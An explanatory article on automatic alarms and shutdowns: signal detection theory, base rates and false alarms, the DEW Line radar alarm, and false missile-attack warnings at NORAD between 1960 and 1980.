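# Automatic alarms and shutdowns set off by ambiguous signals

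## How an alarm decides, and why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

An alarm is a device or procedure that alerts people to a possible danger when a measured quantity, such as heat, smoke or the strength of a radar echo, passes a set level. An automatic shutdown stops the equipment without waiting for a person to act. Both rely on indirect evidence. A smoke detector, for example, measures particles in the air, which can come from burnt toast as well as from a fire. Because the same reading can come from a danger or from something harmless, the designer has to decide in advance which readings will trigger the alarm. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed between the late 1940s and the 1960s, is the mathematics of that choice.

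### Noise and the threshold

A radar set sends out a pulse of radio energy and measures what comes back. Its circuits also generate random electrical noise, and a receiver sensitive enough to detect a distant aircraft will pick up that noise too. A sketch in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Marcum's and Swerling's Data on Target Detection by a Pulsed Radar* (1962) traces a noise voltage over a short period with no target present. The voltage crosses the lowest of three marked levels seven times, the middle one five times and the highest twice. An automatic radar set to the lowest level would have made seven false reports of aircraft. Raising the level gets rid of most of these reports, but the radar may then miss a real echo that arrives when the noise happens to be low.

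A detector, human or machine, reports a danger when the evidence reaches a certain level, called the threshold. When the danger is present, a report is a hit and silence is a miss. A report when the danger is absent is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions that do.

J. I. Marcum, whose 1947 memorandum for the RAND Corporation founded the statistical treatment of radar detection, tied the threshold to how long a radar would run before noise alone triggered a report. He used the period over which the chance of at least one false alarm is 50 percent. If that period contains n independent decisions, each with false-alarm probability P, then (1 − P)ⁿ = 0.5, and for large n this gives P ≈ 0.69/n. Suppose a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, sorts the returns from each pulse into 100 bands of distance,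 and makes a new decision for every band and every pulse. It makes 100,000 decisions a second, so a false-alarm probability of seven in ten million per decision gives even odds of a false alarm within ten seconds. Extending that period to a little over a day requires a probability ten thousand times smaller. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory explained that search radars usually get very strict settings because every false detection wastes time, while a radar already following a target can tolerate an occasional error.

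### Two overlapping curves

The theory treats other sources of ambiguity in the same way as noise in a circuit. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a person on a foggy street who thinks there may be footsteps and a figure ahead. In the theory, such clues add up to a single number, the strength of the evidence, which varies between occasions even when the facts are the same. Over many occasions with nobody there, its values form a bell curve. Over many occasions with somebody there, they form a second bell curve, shifted towards higher values. The two curves overlap, so a value in the overlap could occur whether or not somebody is there.

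The distance between the two peaks, divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's width), is the detector's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". Anyone with a record of hits and false alarms can estimate it by converting each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtracting the second from the first. Landy works an example in which an observer scores 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one; d′ comes to about 1.17. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which causes some confusion.)

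Moving the threshold does not change d′. If a detector's two peaks lie two standard deviations apart, a threshold midway between them catches 84% of dangers and gives a false alarm on 16% of harmless occasions. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to about 2%, but the detector then misses half of all dangers. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useless detector's curve is a straight diagonal, because its hits and false alarms rise together. A better detector's curve bulges towards the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. The designer can reach any point on a curve by moving the threshold, but getting a better curve requires a better sensor or more evidence.

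*The history of the ROC curve* (Huijzer, 2024) found no evidence in the early papers that the curve came from the radar rooms of the Second World War, where popular histories often place it. British wartime operators judged the trace on the screen by eye, and none of Marcum's graphs plots hits against false alarms. The name appears in 1953 in American technical reports by Wesley Peterson, Theodore Birdsall and William Fox. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where the psychologist Wilson Tanner applied their mathematics of ideal receivers to human senses (Acoustics Today, 2021). *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) treated a person watching for a faint light on a lit background as a detector of the same kind, with noise in the evidence and a threshold for saying yes. David Green and John Swets published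 the field's standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966.

### What each error costs

The curve shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) showed that several competing definitions of the best receiver lead to the same design. The receiver computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading if a signal is present divided by its probability if there is only noise, and answers yes when the ratio exceeds a chosen level. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox wrote that this level depends on the tolerable rate of false alarms, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the errors. The British radar theorist Philip Woodward had made the same point in 1953, in a passage that Huijzer quotes, writing that the right balance depends partly on "the kind of disaster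 which would result from mistakes".

The level follows from a short calculation. Let p be the base rate, meaning how often the danger occurs among all the occasions on which the detector decides. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M, and let correct answers cost nothing. For a given reading x:

- sounding the alarm has an expected cost of F × P(no danger | x);
- staying silent has an expected cost of M × P(danger | x).

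The alarm is the cheaper choice when P(danger | x) / P(no danger | x) exceeds F/M. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the left-hand side equal to the likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p). Rearranged, the rule is to act when

**likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)**

The best threshold rises as a danger gets rarer and falls as a miss gets worse relative to a false alarm. For a rare catastrophe, both effects are large. For example, the detector with peaks two standard deviations apart might watch for a danger that occurs once in a million checks. If the two errors are equally bad, the rule puts the threshold so high that the detector would catch about two real dangers in a billion, so its owner might as well switch it off. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the rule puts the threshold midway between the peaks, and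 the detector gives some 159,000 false alarms for every million checks. Each setting is the best that a detector of that quality can do, given the relative harm of the two errors.

Landy points out that airport baggage screeners and radiologists work under this tension, since bombs and tumours are rare and missing one is terrible. How well people handle it is less clear than early work suggested. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, reported experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. Later experiments, according to Landy, typically find that people move their threshold in the right direction when probabilities or payoffs become lopsided, but not far enough, and that they choose it poorly when the danger is very rare or very common.

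### One true alarm in a thousand

Much better detectors exist than the one in that example. Suppose one catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm on only one in every 1,000 harmless checks, which corresponds to a d′ of about 5.4. Suppose again that a real event occurs once in a million checks. A million checks will include, on average, one real event, which the detector will almost certainly report, and 999,999 harmless checks, which will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one in 1,001 alarms is true, so the predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) is about 0.1%.

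An alarm in this case is 99.9% likely to be false, although many people would expect a detector that is right on 99.9% of harmless occasions to deserve 99.9% confidence when it sounds. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions that set off the detector, whereas the predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. When nearly every occasion is harmless, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance of danger from one in a million to about one in a thousand. By the cost rule, acting on it is justified if a miss would do more than about 1,010 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easily true of a smoke detector in a house and much less obviously true of an order to evacuate a city.

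A second sensor of the same quality changes the picture, provided that its errors are independent of the first one's. If the system reports a danger only when both agree, the false-alarm rate is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. A million checks then yield about one false alarm and 0.98 true ones, so that about half of all alarms are true. Acting now pays even if a miss costs only slightly more than a false alarm. The price is a doubling of the misses, from 1% of real events to about 2%, since either sensor can now block a true report. (Two-out-of-three voting, common in reactor protection, softens that trade.)

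This improvement depends on the multiplication, which is valid only if no shared cause makes both sensors err. Two thermometers beside the same leaking steam pipe will both read high, and two radars of the same design may both report the same flock of birds. The table assumes that some share of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that also triggers false alarms in the other, but that their misses are independent.

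| Arrangement | False alarms per million checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two sensors, errors fully independent | 1 | about 50% |
| Two sensors, 1 false alarm in 100 has a shared cause | 11 | about 8% |
| Two sensors, 1 false alarm in 10 has a shared cause | 101 | about 1% |
| Two sensors, every false alarm has a shared cause | 1,000 | 0.1% |

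If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, most of the gain from adding the second is lost, and if the sensors always err together, the second adds nothing. Testing will rarely expose the problem beforehand. In 10,000 harmless checks, neither a pair with independent errors nor a pair with that 1% overlap would be likely to produce a joint false alarm. Engineers therefore look for a second reading from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, because two such sensors have fewer causes of error in common. They may still share a power supply, a cable or the computer that combines their readings.

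### Alarms and trips

So far "acting" has meant sounding an alarm, which leaves the judgment to a person. That person can look out of the window, telephone another station or wait for the next reading, and any of these may supply the independent evidence that the first sensor lacked. A trip, also called a tripwire, automatically stops or disconnects a system when a monitored value crosses a limit, without anyone reviewing the decision first. A false alarm may take up a few minutes of a person's time and reduce their trust in the device, whereas a spurious (unnecessary) trip has all the consequences of stopping the system.

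The usual reason to make a shutdown automatic is that people may not have time to respond. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier collision warning gives a driver more time to respond but is more often unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the hazard would have cleared by itself. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less time to respond. When a danger develops faster than anyone can check a reading, a designer who wants protection has to let the machine act.

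Every trip rests on the assumption that stopping is safe. A system's safe state is the condition the trip is meant to put it in, such as a reactor shut down or a car stopped. Some designers extend the assumption to the protective device and make it fail-closed, so that its failure stops the system. For example, compressed air holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose lets the air out and halts the train. A fail-closed design prevents a broken device from leaving the system unguarded, but the device's own faults can then cause spurious trips.

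Under the cost rule, the evidence needed for a trip depends heavily on how safe it is to stop. Landy's general version also assigns values to correct answers, so the ratio F/M becomes the loss from acting on a harmless occasion divided by the benefit of acting on a real danger. Suppose that an unchecked danger does 1,000 units of harm and a stop does 1. The ratio is 1/999, and weak evidence justifies a trip. Now suppose that stopping does 500 units of harm whether or not the danger is real, as it might for an aircraft engine during take-off. The loss from a spurious trip and the benefit of a justified one are then both 500, so the ratio is 1. The evidence needed has risen about a thousandfold, although the sensor and the danger are unchanged. If stopping does as much harm as the danger it averts, the benefit is zero and no reading, however strong, can justify the trip. A weapon that launches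 automatically on a sensor reading poses an even harder problem, because there is no safe state to return to after a launch.

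## Radar watchkeepers and the first automatic radar alarm, 1941–1957

The radar sets of 1941 had no automatic alarm. An operator watched a screen, decided whether a mark on it was an aircraft, and telephoned an officer, who decided what to do. On 7 December, the operators at Opana, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, detected the Japanese aircraft on their way to attack Pearl Harbor, but the officer they telephoned thought the aircraft were American bombers.

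Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were practising with the set at 7:02 that morning when the echo appeared. According to Hawaii Aviation's *December 7, 1941*, Lockard suspected a fault and adjusted the controls before concluding that he was looking at two large groups of aeroplanes. Elliott plotted them 137 miles to the north and telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where the staff who plotted radar reports had just left. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who took the report, was on his second day of training, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. Lockard told him that the flight was the largest he had ever seen on the equipment. He also mentioned that it was coming from an unusual direction, as he recalled in Secrets of Radar's *Don't worry about it, he said* (2015). Tyler told him not to worry about it. A squadron of B-17 bombers was due from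 the mainland, and it met the Japanese planes during the attack. The privates followed the echo until 7:39, when it merged with the permanent echo from the surrounding mountains, according to the Monmouth Timeline. The first bombs fell at 7:55, according to DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana, Pearl Harbor, Hawaii*.

The operators detected the attack, but Tyler misjudged whose aircraft they were, which a radar echo does not show. His guess followed the base rates, since he expected friendly bombers that morning and nobody had ever attacked the island from the air. He took little account of the size and direction of the flight, or of the harm a mistake would do. Suppose he thought friendly bombers a thousand times as likely as an attack, and that an attack was ten times as likely as a squadron of B-17s to produce so large an echo from that direction. The odds would still have been a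 hundred to one against an attack. Even at those odds, an alert would have been the better choice if a missed attack did more than a hundred times the harm of a needless alert, and this attack caused more than 2,400 casualties.

### Mackworth's clock

Lockard and Elliott's echo was hard to overlook, but British airmen hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay had to spot small blips during long flights. Even trained, motivated observers missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, describes his experiments as the first systematic laboratory work on sustained attention.

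Mackworth's Clock Test was a simplified version of the radar watch. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one step every second. It jumped two steps at once 12 times in 20 minutes, and the observer had to report each jump. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Detections fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and went on falling, more slowly, for the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. According to Noyes, in a history of research on people who supervise machines, Mackworth showed that shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback all improved performance, as did amphetamines in the short term.

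In many vigilance experiments, hits and false alarms both decline as a watch goes on while sensitivity (d′) stays much the same, so the observer's threshold for reporting a signal must have risen. Observers may be adjusting to the base rate as they learn how rare signals are, but a submarine hunter also has to allow for the consequences of a miss. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as picking out faint signals from a rapid stream of similar events. Expectations also carry over from training. People who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards than people who trained with rare ones, whichever rate they then met.

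### A watch in the Arctic

A radar station in an empty region very rarely has an aircraft to detect, but missing one could be disastrous. In 1952 a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recommended building a chain of such stations across the Arctic, to give the United States three to six hours' warning of Soviet bombers. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, which opened in 1957, had 57 stations between Alaska and Baffin Island. An ordinary air-defence radar station employed several hundred people, ten to fifteen of them watching screens. The DEW Line's planners wanted about ten people per station in all, so nobody could spend the whole day at a screen.

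MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had less than five months to deliver the first ten radars, and it gave the engineer Robert Naka the job of designing an alarm. According to Naka and Ward's *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (2000), psychologists at the laboratory had already been studying radar operators, and operators at a working station in North Truro, Massachusetts, were missing many echoes. The psychologists thought these operators were falling asleep about twenty minutes into the watch, although none would admit it.

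To test the idea, the psychologists put people in a small darkened room with a voltmeter whose needle stood at either zero or mid-scale, and asked them to press a button when it was at mid-scale. Signals averaged 60 an hour, and after 20 minutes the watchers were missing 40% of them. They were looking elsewhere or had fallen asleep. Poor eyesight or reluctance to report a doubtful signal might explain misses on Mackworth's clock, but they can hardly explain these, because nobody looking at the voltmeter could mistake one position for the other. In a second version, a small light came on from time to time, and the watcher had to press another button to acknowledge it. Watchers who had these brief interruptions missed fewer signals.

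### From echo to bell

Lincoln's first solution was to let the crew listen for aircraft while they did other work. An aircraft's motion and its propellers alter the radar echo at frequencies that people can hear. The engineers heard a low drone when they tracked an aircraft continuously, and something more like a burp when the beam swept across it. In tests, listeners did best with sounds near 500 hertz that lasted at least a quarter of a second. The designers therefore slowed the antenna from the usual six turns a minute to two, which kept the beam on each aircraft for about that long. They still doubted that a busy person would catch every burp, so they added an automatic circuit, the Radalarm X-1, as a backup, though they thought it might perform worse than a human listener.

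1. The radar sent out 400 pulses a second. After each pulse an electronic switch, called a range gate, opened for 30 millionths of a second and admitted only the echoes from a band of distance 2.5 nautical miles deep. Each radar had six of these gates. An aircraft approaching at 300 knots takes half a minute to cross such a band, which is also the time the antenna took to turn once, so the beam would strike it there at least once.
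2. A filter removed the echoes of fixed objects. A hillside returns the same echo from every pulse and adds only to a hum at 400 hertz and its multiples, which the filter blocked. The echo of a moving aircraft changes slightly from one pulse to the next, and these changes form a tone that could pass. The tone went to a loudspeaker and, in parallel, to the alarm circuit.
3. The circuit averaged the strength of the signal over a quarter of a second, or 100 pulses. Brief peaks of noise tend to average out over that time, while an aircraft's signal persists.
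4. The averaged current drove a meter relay, a commercially available meter with two needles. One needle showed the strength of the current. A technician set the other by hand to mark the threshold, and when the moving needle touched it, an electrical contact closed. The moving needle's own sluggishness, which the engineers measured at about a quarter of a second, did the averaging in the third step.
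5. The contact rang a bell. A further circuit kept the bell silent while the antenna pointed towards friendly radars whose transmissions might have set it off.

Naka wanted no more than one false alarm a day from each radar. To find out how strict the threshold had to be, he counted the decisions that the circuit made. A beam 3.6 degrees wide divides the full circle into 100 directions, which gives

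**100 directions × 6 gates × 2 turns a minute × 1,440 minutes = 1,728,000 decisions a day**

One false alarm a day therefore requires a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,728,000 per decision, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary air-defence practice allowed one false alarm per turn of the antenna, or one every ten seconds, and operators used the following turns to sort aircraft from noise. That comes to 8,640 false alarms a day, which would be intolerable if each one rang a bell.

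Because the threshold was strict, the radar needed a strong echo. The designers wanted a better than 99% chance of detecting an aircraft by the time it had crossed the radar's coverage. The beam would pass over the aircraft several times, so a 90% chance per pass was enough. Two independent passes would both miss it only once in a hundred times. For 90% detection and a false-alarm probability of 6 × 10⁻⁷, the standard curves give a required signal-to-noise ratio of about 13 decibels, or a signal about 20 times as powerful as the noise. A B-29 bomber flying straight at the radar would return an echo that strong from about 70 nautical miles, and test flights with a B-29 confirmed this figure. The stations stood about 100 nautical miles apart, so this range left only a modest margin.

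The calculation covers only noise generated inside the receiver. Naka and Ward mention that the ground, the sea, rain and the aurora also return signals that compete with an aircraft's, but they leave these out.

### The listener and the circuit

The laboratory then compared the circuit with a group of listeners. The experimenters set both to two false alarms an hour, so that neither could gain by reporting more readily, and measured how many signals each detected at different strengths. The circuit and the listeners performed about equally well. Rougher comparisons between the circuit and operators watching a screen gave similar results. Both usually detected the same aircraft, though occasionally one detected an aircraft the other missed.

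The same test also measured the effect of moving the threshold needle. The circuit gave two false alarms an hour at a setting of 35 on the meter and about one a week at 40. The experimenters observed none at 50. Moving the needle from 35 to 40 thus cut false alarms more than three hundredfold, but a stronger signal was needed for the same detection rate. On this evidence the alarm was as good as a person who was paying attention, without the risk of falling asleep.

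### Geese, ice and bush pilots

The first trouble came at a training site near Streator, Illinois, where crews connected the radars to the power supply that ran the heating and ventilating compressors. Starting a compressor set off false alarms, and the crews reported that the radars were broken. The stations in the far north avoided that mistake but had other disturbances that the calculation had not covered.

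The Flutter radar, a second type of radar that covered the low-altitude gaps between the main search radars, was the worst affected. Its transmitter was at one station and its receiver at the next, and an aircraft flying between them disturbed the signal and set off an alarm. The designers expected birds to be a problem, so they angled the antennas away from the direct line between stations and added a filter against slow-moving targets. *A History of the DEW Line 1946-1964* (Ray, 1965), an official history for the US Air Defense Command, gives the filter's cut-off as 125 miles an hour. Birds and bush pilots still caused many false alarms. Better handling of receiver noise could not prevent the alarms from bush pilots, because the radar was correctly detecting aircraft while the crews were looking for bombers.

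In the summer of 1958 the Air Force tested a 13-station stretch of the line for four months. Its bombers and other large aircraft crossed the line 73 times, and the search radars detected them every time. The radars' alarms went off about 9,750 times, and the evaluators judged only 14% of them genuine. If the count covered the whole period, the stretch produced about 67 false alarms a day, or roughly ten for each station that had a search radar, whereas Naka had aimed at one a day per radar. The evaluators suspected clouds, ice floes and electronic interference. A predictive value of 14% is high for a detector of rare events, but the evaluators counted an alarm as genuine if any real aircraft set it off, and none of the aircraft was attacking.

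The Flutter radars did worse. They detected 79% of 49 known crossings and at times gave as many as four false alarms a minute. Ray wrote that the technicians lost confidence in them and tended to ignore both the lights and the sounds. Psychologists later measured this reaction in the laboratory. *Trigger for Atomic Holocaust* (1997), by the Parks Canada historian David Neufeld, quotes a 1958 field report that operators were cancelling the alarm without looking at the scope. Sam Lightman, a technician who looked after the equipment in the early 1960s, told Neufeld: "We either got nothing or we got geese." When crews ignore alarms, the radar's detection rate overstates the protection it gives. If technicians checked only half of the alarms, they would notice about 40% of aircraft, even though the radar detected 79%. In July 1963 the Air Force closed the 28 stations that served only the Flutter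 system, which left 29 on the main line.

The search radars stayed, but their crews switched the alarms off. Accounts differ on when they did so. Jeffrey and Kelley, two former technicians, write in their memoir *The Life of a DEWLine Radician* that crews quickly abandoned the alarm because it was difficult to adjust and prone to false alarms. Ray describes an inspection in 1962 at which crews were still complaining of false alarms, and Neufeld found that the alarm was usually off by the mid-1980s, so practice probably varied between stations. Naka and Ward think the most likely reason is that operators had trouble tuning the oscillator on which the detection of moving aircraft depended. That fits the technicians' complaint, recorded by Neufeld, that the alarm's sensitivity varied too much.

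The laboratory result is compatible with the crews' distrust, because the test removed most of the differences that existed in service between the operator and the alarm circuit. It set both to the same false-alarm rate and gave both the same brief sound to judge. On the DEW Line, nothing held the circuit to that rate, and the operator had more evidence than the circuit did. Jeffrey and Kelley describe how an operator marked a new echo on the glass with a grease pencil and waited for two or three more sweeps to see its speed and direction before reporting it. If the echo vanished on the next sweep, the operator had only made a pencil mark, whereas the circuit rang after a quarter of a second of evidence and each false alarm called somebody away from other work.

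Ray does not compare missed aircraft before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the stations detected more without the alarm. In the 1958 test, some console operators reported none of their targets, and only reports from neighbouring stations filled the gap. The Air Defense Command nonetheless asked for a continuous watch on the screens, which began in January 1959. Stations that had planned for three or four technicians came to need seven. By then the antenna took 48 seconds to turn, and a watch could last four to eight hours. Anyone who fell asleep and missed an aircraft lost the job and left on the next plane south. To stay awake, operators called the console at the next station and talked.

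## False warnings of missile attack in the United States, 1960–1980

The DEW Line watched for bombers, which would take hours to arrive, but a missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes. By the early 1960s new radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), could give about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified records. The radars reported to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Several times between 1960 and 1980, NORAD's equipment reported an attack that was not happening. In 1960 a radar received a real echo and its computer misread it. The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from the computers that handled the sensors' data, although no sensor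 had detected anything.

### Moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960 the BMEWS radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the rising moon. NORAD received a report of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent, according to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The staff soon recognised the report as false. According to a popular account, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, was suspicious because the computer placed the missiles only 3,500 kilometres away, could not predict where they would land, and reported far more than the four missiles that American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had. In the same account, Slemon also checks with radars in Alaska and England that had not yet entered service, so it may not be fully reliable.

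A timing error could plausibly explain the odd distance. A radar calculates distance from the time between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer times the echo from the latest pulse, it places the moon thousands of kilometres away instead of 384,000.

A higher threshold would not have prevented this alarm, because the echo was strong and came from a solid object. The 99.9 percent figure presumably described how closely the echoes matched the pattern of incoming missiles. It cannot have taken into account how rare real attacks are, so it greatly overstated the chance that this one was real.

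### A second kind of sensor

From 1970 the United States had satellites that detected the infrared light of a missile's burning motor. Radars then tracked the missile as it came into view. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system after the alarms of June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), called this combination a fundamental feature of the design. The military term for independent confirmation by sensors based on different physical principles is dual phenomenology. The moon reflects radar pulses but does not look like a rocket motor. Sunlight on clouds can look like one, as it did to a Soviet satellite in 1983, but it produces no radar track.

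In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) estimated that a satellite would report a launch within about two minutes and that a radar would confirm it between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. Marsh allowed three more minutes to carry out an order to retaliate. The President would then have 17 to 21 minutes to decide how to respond to missiles launched from the Soviet Union. A missile from a submarine 1,000 miles offshore would land after about 12 minutes, so the President would have three minutes at best, and no time if confirmation took 9.5 minutes.

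### Three conferences

Officers judged the warnings at four command posts: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. They used three levels of telephone conference.

1. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared what their screens showed.
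2. If a threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also started precautions to help the forces survive an attack.
3. A missile attack conference would bring in the President. None had ever taken place except as an exercise. Jimmy Carter joined a simulated one on 6 October 1977, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

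Hart and Goldwater published counts for January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Number | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 | nearly seven a day |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 | about two a week |
| Threat assessment | 4 | one every four and a half months |
| Missile attack | 0 | none |

Other sources give slightly different totals. Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, counted 148 possible threats, but the senators' figures of 78 for 1979 and 69 for 1980 add up to 147. Phillips also counted five threat assessments, as did *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. The fifth was the alarm of 6 June 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that officers kept it below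 that level. Marsh's figures, which came from NORAD, also show two threat assessments in each year, so the correct total is probably four.

No attack took place, so the predictive value was zero at every level. This is a poor measure of the system's quality, because without an attack even an excellent detector can produce only false alarms. If an attack came once a century and every level detected it, the rates in the table would give about 9,800 conferences on possible threats and 270 threat assessments per century. The chance that the attack was real would be about one in 9,800 for a duty officer joining a conference and about one in 270 for a general joining a threat assessment. Screening at the first conference would therefore raise the chance some 37 times, but an alarm that reached a threat assessment would still almost certainly be false.

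Odds of that size can justify starting a bomber's engines, because a real attack could destroy the aircraft on the ground and a needless start does little harm, but they cannot justify firing a missile, which nobody can call back. SAC could therefore start its bombers' engines on much weaker evidence than the President would need to order a missile launch.

Two of the four threat assessments began with something real. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the rules technically required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the Secretary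 of Defense. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom called the experience "very chilling" and wondered how anyone would use the four or five minutes that remained.

The other case was a real launch. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. One missile's possible landing points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, five minutes into the threat assessment conference, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

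The remaining two alarms came from NORAD's own equipment. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records. These faults were rare compared with the total of about a hundred possible threats a year, but they caused half of the threat assessments. One reason may be that a faulty computer can show thousands of missiles, while a natural source or a falling rocket usually looks like one or a few.

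### Exercise data, 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the missiles appeared to be heading for command centres, bomber bases and missile silos, the kind of attack officers had trained for. Programmers had written the data to look like an attack, so unlike the moon echoes, the data contained no oddities for an alert officer to notice.

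The command posts convened a threat assessment conference. Crews in the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, and bomber crews went to their aircraft. At least ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the President would direct a nuclear war, though Carter was not on board. Meanwhile, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that neither showed any missiles, and the officers cancelled the alert within minutes. NORAD later told Senator Hart that its staff had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start.

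The first press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Its commander, General James Hartinger, wrote four months later that he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get one for lack of money. After the alarm it got a $16 million test centre outside the headquarters. GAO concluded that this type of false alarm should not recur, since nobody would now test software on the live system.

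The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter on 14 November that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried about press reports that nobody had informed America's leaders during the alarm. The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviet concern reasonable and the reply childish. The danger was that the other side might detect the precautions without knowing that a false alarm had caused them, and take precautions of its own.

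### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages over them. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the messages began to fail, and the device randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody acted. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, to Carter, gives timings for the longer alarm that followed on 3 June. Combined with Hart and Goldwater's account, they give this sequence:

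- At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count quickly jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed nothing.
- Within two minutes SAC sent its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board.
- Six minutes after the first report, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
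- After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. The duty officer convened a missile display conference. The display then showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.
- The duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. Under standing procedures, that step set the Pacific Command's airborne command post in motion. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.
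- The conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. In November 1979, they had only the first of these clues.

NORAD then ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June, the displays showed false missiles again, and SAC's crews restarted their engines. This time NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. A software change made since 3 June should have caught the error but did not. Engineers eventually blamed the chip, though Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again in tests.

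NORAD and SAC made several changes:

- NORAD replaced the imitation attack warnings with ordinary test messages, so a single wrong digit could no longer turn a line check into a report of an attack.
- New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message's contents and sent with it, which lets the receiver detect altered digits.
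- A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving. Before June 1980 they had no way to see it.
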